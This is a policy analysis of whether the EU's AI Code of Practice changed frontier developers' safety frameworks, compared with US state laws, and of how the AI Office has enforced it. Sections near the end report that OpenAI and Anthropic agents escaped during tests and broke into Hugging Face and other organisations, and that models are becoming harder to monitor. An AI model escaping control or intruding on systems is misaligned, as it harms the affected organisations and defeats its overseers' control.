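Before the Code, the three companies fell short mainly in the risks they covered and in accountability to outsiders. All three left out manipulation. Anthropic also had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Google had the least in place on incident reporting and on who makes decisions.

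Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their written frameworks considerably, and more than the claim predicts. OpenAI wrote a new framework around the Code's four risks, Google revised its framework twice, and Anthropic added a second while weakening its first. Independent reviewers' grades for all three rose over the same year. By comparison, Amazon did not change its framework's text for at least six months after signing, and Mistral published none that outsiders can readily find. Much of the new text at the leading labs describes what they already did, but the Model Reports, incident deadlines and regular reassessments are new obligations. It is still unclear whether the labs now make different decisions about training and release.

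The evidence for the Code's influence is strongest at OpenAI, which names it as one of the reasons for its new framework. At Google, the evidence is similar wording and timing, and some of the changes, such as the closer attention to internal use, go beyond what the Code clearly requires. Anthropic tied its compliance framework to California's law, so the Code's most likely contribution there is the coverage of manipulation. The Code may also have limited Anthropic's retreat, but that depends on what Anthropic would have done without it.

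## Whether the Code or something else caused the changes

Microsoft and the three leading labs all expanded their safety frameworks within a year of the Code's publication. They had other reasons to do so, including an earlier promise, the AI Act itself, new American laws, pressure from customers and the growing abilities of their models. The order of events narrows these down a little:

| Date | Possible cause | What companies did |
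| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul commitments | – |
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for publishing a framework | Amazon and Microsoft publish theirs |
| July 2025 | European Commission publishes the Code (10 July) | Most signatories sign by 1 August |
| August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for new systemic-risk models (2 August) | – |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 (29 September) | Google adds manipulation (22 September) |
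| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | – |
| February 2026 | – | Microsoft revises its framework |
| April 2026 | – | Google revises its framework again; Meta publishes a fuller one |
| May 2026 | – | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 (6 July) | – |

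A law can cause changes before it takes effect, because companies often prepare early. Google added manipulation to its safety framework a week before California enacted SB 53, but the bill had been public since January. Illinois acted too late to explain much of the change.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish policies on evaluating and managing severe risks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and METR counts four more that joined later. Amazon and Microsoft both published frameworks that month, so the deadline most likely explains the timing. The Code came five months later, so it can't explain the thresholds, tests and safeguards already in these two frameworks.

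Drafts of the Code may have had some influence before July 2025, though. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, replaced an earlier version based on the Code's third draft. Companies could therefore roughly anticipate the requirements and start preparing. If they did, a comparison that begins in July 2025 counts some of the Code's effect as existing practice and so understates it.

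The Seoul promise was not enough by itself, since Mistral and IBM made it too and still had no published framework in December 2025.

### What the AI Act would have required anyway

The AI Act is the hardest cause to separate from the Code, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) cites the relevant parts of the Act under each commitment. For example, the commitment to adopt a Framework is based mainly on Article 55(1). The Act's duties began only 23 days after the Code came out, so the timing of a company's changes doesn't show which of the two caused them.

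How much credit the Code deserves also depends on what it is compared with. With no EU rules, companies would have had only their own promises and American law to follow. With the Act but no Code, they would still have had duties under Article 55, but each company would have had to work out how to meet them. Article 55 doesn't mention measurable tiers, forecasts or manipulation. Only the second comparison isolates the Code's effect, and by that comparison the Code deserves much less credit.

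### Three similar American laws

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That is ten times the AI Act's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models inside the company.

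New York and Illinois copied most of this:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
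| Framework duty | Write, publish and follow one | Same, with more detail | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois thresholds and incident deadline come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the version the governor signed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the final law requires annual audits. New York had planned an audit too, but dropped it after heavy industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

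The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Only California's has taken effect, in January 2026, after Google had added manipulation and Anthropic had published its compliance framework. Microsoft's change log also mentions New York's RAISE Act, but the state amended that law a month after Microsoft's revision and it doesn't take effect until 2027, so Microsoft can only have been preparing for it.

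### Which companies do these laws cover?

The compute threshold matters more than the revenue test for the companies in this comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are far above $500 million in revenue, but none of their documented models comes close to 10^26 operations:

| Company | Highest compute estimate for a documented model | Share of 10^26 | Does SB 53 require a framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
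| Microsoft | 2.2 × 10^25 (MAI-Base-2) | 22% | Not because of this model |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Large 2) | 21% | Probably not |
| Amazon | 1.3 × 10^25 (Ergo, if it trained on 40 trillion tokens) | 13% | Not because of this model |
| IBM | 5.7 × 10^23 (Granite 3.0 8B) | 0.6% | Very probably not |
| Aleph Alpha | 5.0 × 10^23 (Kolibri) | 0.5% | Very probably not |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not disclosed | – | Yes, and both have published one for this purpose |
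| Google, Meta and xAI | Not disclosed | – | Probably |

Even large errors in these estimates would rarely change the answer. Amazon would have had to train Ergo on about 300 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^14 tokens

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models also fall outside New York's definition, and California's definition is nearly identical. Selling access to OpenAI's models therefore doesn't bring Microsoft under either law. But a developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, and Amazon or Microsoft may have started one without announcing it. Amazon also hasn't disclosed the compute for Nova Premier.

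Because SB 53 has a higher compute threshold than the EU's rules, it is a weaker alternative explanation for changes at less prepared signatories than at the leading labs. When Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, its best-known in-house model was MAI-1-preview. The cluster that trained that model would have taken about three weeks to reach the EU threshold and about 30 weeks to reach California's. EU law was therefore much more likely than SB 53 to apply to Microsoft at the time. Microsoft still cited SB 53, presumably because it planned to train larger models.

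The state laws may also be overturned. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's and California's could be prime targets. If these laws were overturned, it would be useful to see which parts of the frameworks companies kept.

### Where the Code and SB 53 differ

The Code and California's law both ask for thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessment and a yearly review. California's legislature noted that major developers already published frameworks as "an industry best practice", and the Code's drafters also drew on the leading labs' policies. So the companies' frameworks resemble the rules partly because the rules were based on what the companies were already doing.

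The differences are more useful for working out what caused a change:

| Subject | The Code's safety chapter | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, plus any other systemic risks found | Weapons, crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models evading control |
| Scale of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
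| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached | The company describes how it defines and assesses them |
| Likelihood and severity of harm | The company must estimate both | No such duty |
| Forecast of reaching the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Required before release, with exceptions, and free access afterwards | The company describes how it uses them |
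| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | A required subject of the framework, with a summary of risk assessments to the state every three months |
| Decision to proceed | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | The company reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding |
| Publication of the framework | A summary, where necessary | The whole framework, with limited redactions |
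| Report on each model | Detailed and confidential | Shorter and public |
| Changes to the framework | Sent to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Published with reasons within 30 days, if material |
| Incident deadline | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53's definition of a cyber risk excludes a model that only helps a human hacker, which is the case most companies' cyber thresholds cover. California requires companies to report the theft of a model's parameters only if someone is killed or injured as a result, while under the Code the theft itself is a serious incident.

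The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also gives outside evaluators unusually detailed rights after a model's release, and SB 53 has no comparable provisions. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its written reasoning, if available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

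California's law is stronger on holding companies to their own commitments. A large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which could also discourage companies from making ambitious promises. Microsoft now reviews its framework every 12 months instead of every six, which is the minimum frequency in both sets of rules, and Anthropic moved its voluntary promises into a document separate from its compliance framework. Fear of penalties isn't the only explanation for either decision, but the changes show that a law can weaken parts of a framework.

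METR has already traced many requirements to their source. When it updated its template in November 2025 to cover SB 53, it marked which parts come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The template still draws mainly on the Code. Additions since the August version include a section on risk reports about internal use, which SB 53 covers more specifically than the Code does.

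The template also gives some idea of how difficult the Code's requirements are. In August, METR proposed a measurable tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can solve half of the offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, it inserted a note that developers should define one. Microsoft and OpenAI may have left manipulation without tiers partly because there was no accepted way to measure it. METR doesn't consider its template state of the art, so a company that copied it would probably still fall short of the Code.

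### Matching changes to their source

A change that matches a requirement found only in the Code is the best available sign of the Code's influence. Sorting the main changes this way gives a mixed picture:

| Change after July 2025 | Companies | Required by the Code? | Required by SB 53? | Likeliest source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation added | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | No | The Code |
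| Likelihood and severity of harm estimated | OpenAI | Yes | No | The Code |
| Security headings in the Code's wording | OpenAI, Google | Yes | No | The Code |
| Loss of control added | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Closer attention to internal use | Google | In general terms | Yes, specifically | SB 53, or the company's own concerns |
| Material revisions published within 30 days | Microsoft | No | Yes | SB 53 |
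| Larger outside study of weapons risks | Amazon | Not this type of study | No | Amazon's earlier promise |

Manipulation is the strongest of these matches, but it isn't conclusive, because companies can take an interest in this risk without the Code. METR lists persuasion and manipulation among the risks in NVIDIA's framework, and NVIDIA did not sign the Code. OpenAI also tested for persuasion before dropping those tests in April 2025.

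Anthropic and OpenAI provide better evidence, because each now has one framework that it describes as voluntary or long-standing and another that it wrote for regulators. At both companies, the older framework leaves out manipulation and the regulatory one includes it. The company, its models and its customers are the same for both frameworks, so they can't explain the difference. Legal duties can explain it, but SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation. That leaves EU rules, and the Code is the part of those rules that requires frameworks to cover manipulation.

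This is good evidence that the Code changed what these companies wrote, but it doesn't show that they changed how they test or release models. It also comes from two leading labs, where the effect should be smallest if the Code mattered most for signatories with thin safety frameworks.

The lack of a match is harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's public summary lacks the forecasts that only the Code requires, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep them in the confidential version.

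### Customers and more capable models

Customers want to know that a model is legal and reliable, which helps to explain IBM's outside audit and Aleph Alpha's detailed training summary. Pressure from customers is less likely to explain changes to the safety frameworks, because a bank may ask its supplier about data protection but has little reason to ask how soon the next model might help someone make a biological weapon.

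Rising model capabilities are a more serious alternative explanation. METR notes that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each concluded that one of their models might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards as a precaution. They would have had to tighten their procedures that summer even without the Code. Amazon likewise improved its filters because a study found that Nova 2.0 Lite could help with planning a radiological attack.

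We would expect such changes to follow a test result and concern the risk it revealed. Amazon's filters fit this description. A new legal category better explains why Microsoft added manipulation as a risk in its framework, since Microsoft published no result suggesting that its models had become dangerously persuasive.

Capabilities and the Code can also both contribute to a change, because a company that builds much more powerful models is more likely to come under the Code's safety chapter, as Microsoft probably has.

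### Meta and xAI

Meta, the most obvious company to compare with the signatories, refused to sign the Code. But in April 2026 it published a fuller safety framework than its earlier one, which had covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also raised Meta's framework grade. Some signatories might therefore have made similar changes even if they had not signed.

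But Meta's improvement doesn't show that the Code was unnecessary. Article 55 applies to Meta if it offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, and SB 53, which took effect three months before Meta's new framework came out, probably applies too. The Code may also have influenced Meta directly, because a company that doesn't sign may have to explain to the AI Office how its own measures compare with the Code's. Comparing signatories with Meta therefore tests only the effect of signing, which could be small even if every company now uses the Code as its standard.

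xAI is the opposite case. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, so any effect of its signature should have appeared in its safety practice. It also resembles the less prepared signatories, since its framework scored slightly below Amazon's and Microsoft's in Stelling and colleagues' study. If the claim were right, xAI should have improved a lot. Instead, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered its framework grade.

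This counts only slightly against the claim. The panel of reviewers changed between editions, and xAI may have given the AI Office more than it published. Without the Code and SB 53, its practice might have worsened even more. Both companies also chose whether to sign. A company might sign because it already plans to improve, or because it expects signing to make regulators more lenient, and these motives would lead to very different results.

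### A simple before-and-after comparison

The claim is about how much some companies changed relative to others, so a single score for each company can't test it. A simple test would measure each group before and after the Code and compare the changes. Two measures are available, though neither covers every company. The first is how many of the Code's four mandatory risks are named in a company's public frameworks, with or without tiers for those risks. It doesn't count automated AI research as loss of control. The second is the change in the Future of Life Institute's framework grade, where moving from C to C+ is one step.

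| Company | Group | Risks named, July 2025 | Risks named, latest | Change in grade, July 2025 to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Less prepared signatory | 2 | 2 (January 2026) | – |
| Microsoft | Less prepared signatory | 2 | 4 | – |
| Mistral | Less prepared signatory | 0 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic | Leading lab | 2 | 4 | Up two steps |
| OpenAI | Leading lab | 2 | 4 | Up one step |
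| Google | Leading lab | 3 | 4 | Up two steps |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | – | – | Down one step |
| Meta | Non-signatory | – | – | Up one step |
| Z.ai | Non-signatory | – | – | Up one step |
| DeepSeek | Non-signatory | – | – | No change |

The table omits IBM and Aleph Alpha because the safety chapter very probably doesn't apply to their models. Including them would show how widely the Code applies rather than how it affects the companies it binds.

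On the first measure, the leading labs added an average of 1.7 risks and the less prepared signatories added 0.7. On the second, the leading labs rose by an average of 1.7 steps and the non-signatories by 0.7. Taken literally, these figures suggest that signing helped and that it helped the leading labs most, which is the opposite of the claim.

The result is very fragile, however, because it depends on one company's revision and another's legal classification. Amazon's yearly review was due in February 2026, just after the latest version counted here. If Amazon added both missing risks, the average for the less prepared signatories would rise to 1.3. If we also left out Mistral, because the safety chapter may not have applied to it for most of the period, the average would be 2.0 and the claim would look right.

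The non-signatories also can't play the part they would in a proper study. Subtracting their change from both groups of signatories has no effect on the comparison between those groups, because it cancels out:

(less prepared − non-signatories) − (leading labs − non-signatories) = less prepared − leading labs

Less prepared signatories and leading labs should each be compared with companies that were similarly prepared but didn't sign. Meta might serve as the comparison for the less prepared signatories, but the leading labs have none, since all the developers with the most mature frameworks signed. Z.ai and DeepSeek are poor comparisons for either group because they are Chinese companies that face different laws and political pressures.

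Another problem is that companies with low scores have more room to improve. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company can go from 0% to 25% on a criterion by adding a vague passage on a subject it had ignored, while a company at 50% has to fix every remaining gap to reach 100%. The same amount of work can therefore raise a weak framework's score more, which would make the Code seem to matter most for thin frameworks even if it affected every company equally. On the count of risks, however, the less prepared signatories added two of the eight they had left to add, while the leading labs added all five of theirs. Extra room to improve doesn't explain why the leading labs came out ahead there.

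Better scoring could solve part of this problem. The same reviewers could grade the July 2025 and current versions of every framework against one set of criteria, without knowing which company wrote which version. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework only once, and the Future of Life Institute has changed both its reviewers and the companies it grades. But consistent scoring would measure only public documents. The table shows no changes for Amazon or Mistral, yet either may have sent the AI Office a complete Framework covering all four risks.

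## Whether enforcement has reached the less prepared signatories

The AI Office should know whether Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have written complete Frameworks, because the Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to submit them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against companies that neglect their duties. Enforcement matters most for signatories with little safety policy of their own. Anthropic might keep testing its models for dangerous capabilities even if nobody checked, since it did so before the Code existed, but a company that is starting only because of the Code has more reason to put the work off.

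### What the Commission can do

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches each power to an article of the Act. If the companies' models carry systemic risk, the Commission could use the powers like this:

| Article | Power | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask Mistral how much compute it used to train Large 4 |
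| 92 | Evaluate a model, and obtain access to it if necessary | Measure how much Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would help an attacker |
| 93 | Require corrective measures or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Make Amazon assess Ergo for harmful manipulation |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a company that never assessed its model's risks |

Evaluations can extend to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum fine, as Wilson Sonsini explains, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

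€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Below that level the fixed amount applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. The maximum is therefore a larger share of turnover for a small signatory than for Google, though the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate.

The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not for departing from the Code. But signing can bring lighter supervision, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. According to a legal analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, this difference in treatment is among the choices that will determine how seriously providers take the EU's approach. The risk is that less prepared companies get the lighter treatment as soon as they sign, before they have shown that they follow the Code.

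Others can prompt the Commission to act. National authorities can ask it to enforce the rules, businesses that build on a model can complain about the provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. In August the Commission also announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Employees may be the most likely to reveal that a company isn't following its Framework, because little of the work behind it is visible from outside.

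### A cooperative first year

Between August 2025 and August 2026, companies had duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission says the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission still regards these talks as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the supervision in this period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

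Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. The official distinguished companies by size, not preparation. Because the less prepared signatories range in size from Mistral to Amazon and Microsoft, the remark doesn't show which of them had been open with the regulator.

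The talks that became public that spring were with the leading labs. In May, according to the American broadcaster KFGO, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

The AI Office's first major incidents then came from the same labs, which in July disclosed breaches of Hugging Face and three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Euronext reported a different account from Commission officials, who said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public.

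### The August 2026 requests

Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, and press coverage is consistent with that date. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some accounts give 29 August, which is three days after the interview was published and probably comes from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

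Virkkunen described two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, and covered:

- how the company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
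- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Mätzler likewise says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. A company could therefore be among the 30 or more recipients without being asked about its safety framework.

There is no public confirmation that Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM or Aleph Alpha received either set of requests. The Commission named no recipients and would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Accounts that list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients of the August requests therefore claim more than the Commission has confirmed. Euractiv asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*,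 reports that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. IBM, WRITER, Almawave and ServiceNow fit the first description because their summaries are missing. If the Commission contacted these companies, enforcement has reached less prepared signatories, but on data and copyright rather than safety.

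Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider about safety because it was already in very close dialogue with some of them. This suggests that it chose companies partly because it knew less about them. Amazon, Microsoft or Mistral could then have been more likely to receive safety questions than a lab that talked to the AI Office every month. But the Commission could just as well have questioned Meta and xAI for the same reason, so this is only a reason not to rule out that the less prepared signatories were questioned.

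### The follow-up with OpenAI and Anthropic

The next requests went to two named companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from them about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to the news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office made the demand after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so the two rounds may overlap.

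In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

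These would be difficult first cases, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

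A case against a company with no Framework could be simpler. If the company were selling a systemic-risk model in the EU without having assessed the risks, it couldn't rely on the exemption for testing. The AI Office would mainly have to establish that the model is covered and that the company had not done that assessment.

### Does attention follow risk?

The Commission may be right to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most capable models and whose agents broke into real organisations. IBM and Aleph Alpha have no known systemic-risk model, so questioning them about severe risks would waste the AI Office's time. Google also has a mature framework, but reports of the October and November requests don't name it, which suggests that the Commission was responding to incidents more than singling out leading labs.

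But attention that follows incidents depends on someone detecting and disclosing them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A company with weaker monitoring might never notice that its model had misbehaved, and would then look safer to a regulator that waits for reports. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office's scientific advisers said in October that they feared many incidents go unreported because leading labs' safety practices are inadequate. That concern should be at least as great for companies with less developed practices.

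The Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral models most likely to qualify as systemic-risk models (Ergo, MAI-Base-2 and Large 4) all appeared after the August requests, so the AI Office could reasonably have treated these companies as less urgent in August. By December the Office had much more reason to ask each company how much compute it had used and whether it had a Framework.

On balance, the focus on risk explains the Commission's first four months better than neglect does. That defence will weaken if the AI Office doesn't look closely at the three newer models. The office could start testing two of them, Large 4 and Ergo, without demanding access, because anyone can download them. It would still need suitable hardware and testers, and they couldn't learn from the weights who makes safety decisions inside either company.

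### Relying on companies' own declarations

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to develop the capacity to verify those claims, such as compute figures and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market.

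A false compute figure matters especially for the less prepared signatories. OpenAI accepts that it provides systemic-risk models, so a false figure would hardly change its duties. Mistral classifies its own models without publishing their compute, so a false figure could determine whether the safety chapter applies to it at all.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that checking numbers would not be enough, because safety claims also depend on judgements that look technical. The paper's example is OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusals of dangerous tasks as successes. OpenAI assumed that the model could have done the tasks it refused, which makes the model look more dangerous.

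Microsoft AI and Mistral, by contrast, reported refusals as evidence of safety. Both methods are defensible because each suits a different question, but a regulator that compared only the percentages could badly misjudge which model is more dangerous. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that providers explain their choice at each one. A company that has never written a safety case would then at least know which decisions it has to defend.

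The Commission responds that it no longer has to take companies at their word. Agence Europe reported that, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. But by early December the Commission had announced only requests for information, and companies' replies are further declarations of their own until somebody checks them.

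### Is the AI Office too small and too slow?

The AI Office needs staff to check signatories' compliance, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed its staffing gaps on low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to represent all member states. When the article was written, the office had well over 100 responsibilities and its safety unit still had no head.

The office has since grown. In the answer reported by Agence Europe, Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and has a panel of 60 independent experts.

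Forty people is not many for this work. If 15 companies had systemic-risk models, the top of the range that the Code's drafters expected, the unit would have about three people per company to read a Framework and several long Model Reports, run tests, follow up incidents and keep up with new releases. Difficult investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could easily occupy many of the staff, leaving less attention for the less prepared signatories even if nobody had decided that they mattered less.

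The complaint about speed is harder to judge. The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, which is fairly quick. But it didn't send requests specifically about the July incidents until about October, and any formal investigation would begin around five months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is slow for an industry where a company can release several new models in that time.

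It is too early, though, to call the Commission slow with the less prepared signatories. Even if the safety chapter covers Large 4 and MAI-Base-2, Mistral's and Microsoft's Frameworks were not due until September and October. The AI Office could be discussing both with the companies in private, as it says it prefers to do.

### Guidance for a company starting from nothing

A company can learn from enforcement that its Framework is inadequate, but it still has to know how to write a better one. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, the part of the safety chapter about who is responsible for risk. The report analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, recommends what to do first, and provides a detailed checklist for allocating four responsibilities.

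A small developer might divide them like this:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board member |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks of particular models | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owner and checking the work | An executive outside research and product development |
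| Risk assurance | Testing whether the whole arrangement works | An internal or outside auditor |

Under this division, the Amazon executive who runs model development could reasonably own the risk, but someone else should monitor how they handle it. The Commission's report also covers the resources these people need, including money, staff, information and computing power. A risk team can't run its own tests, for example, without a share of the company's chips.

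Assigning responsibility for risk is a sensible first step for an unprepared company because, unlike setting tiers for harmful manipulation, it doesn't depend on unsettled science. Within weeks, a company can appoint a risk executive and decide who may block a release, using methods that banks and airlines have had for decades. Those people can then commission the evaluations and write the rest of the Framework.

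But the Commission published the guidance late, more than 15 months after the Code and five weeks after Mistral would have needed a Framework for Large 4. The guidance also concentrates on one of the ten commitments. To draft a full Framework, a company would have to use METR's template or copy its competitors, and it could not learn from either which risks its own models present.
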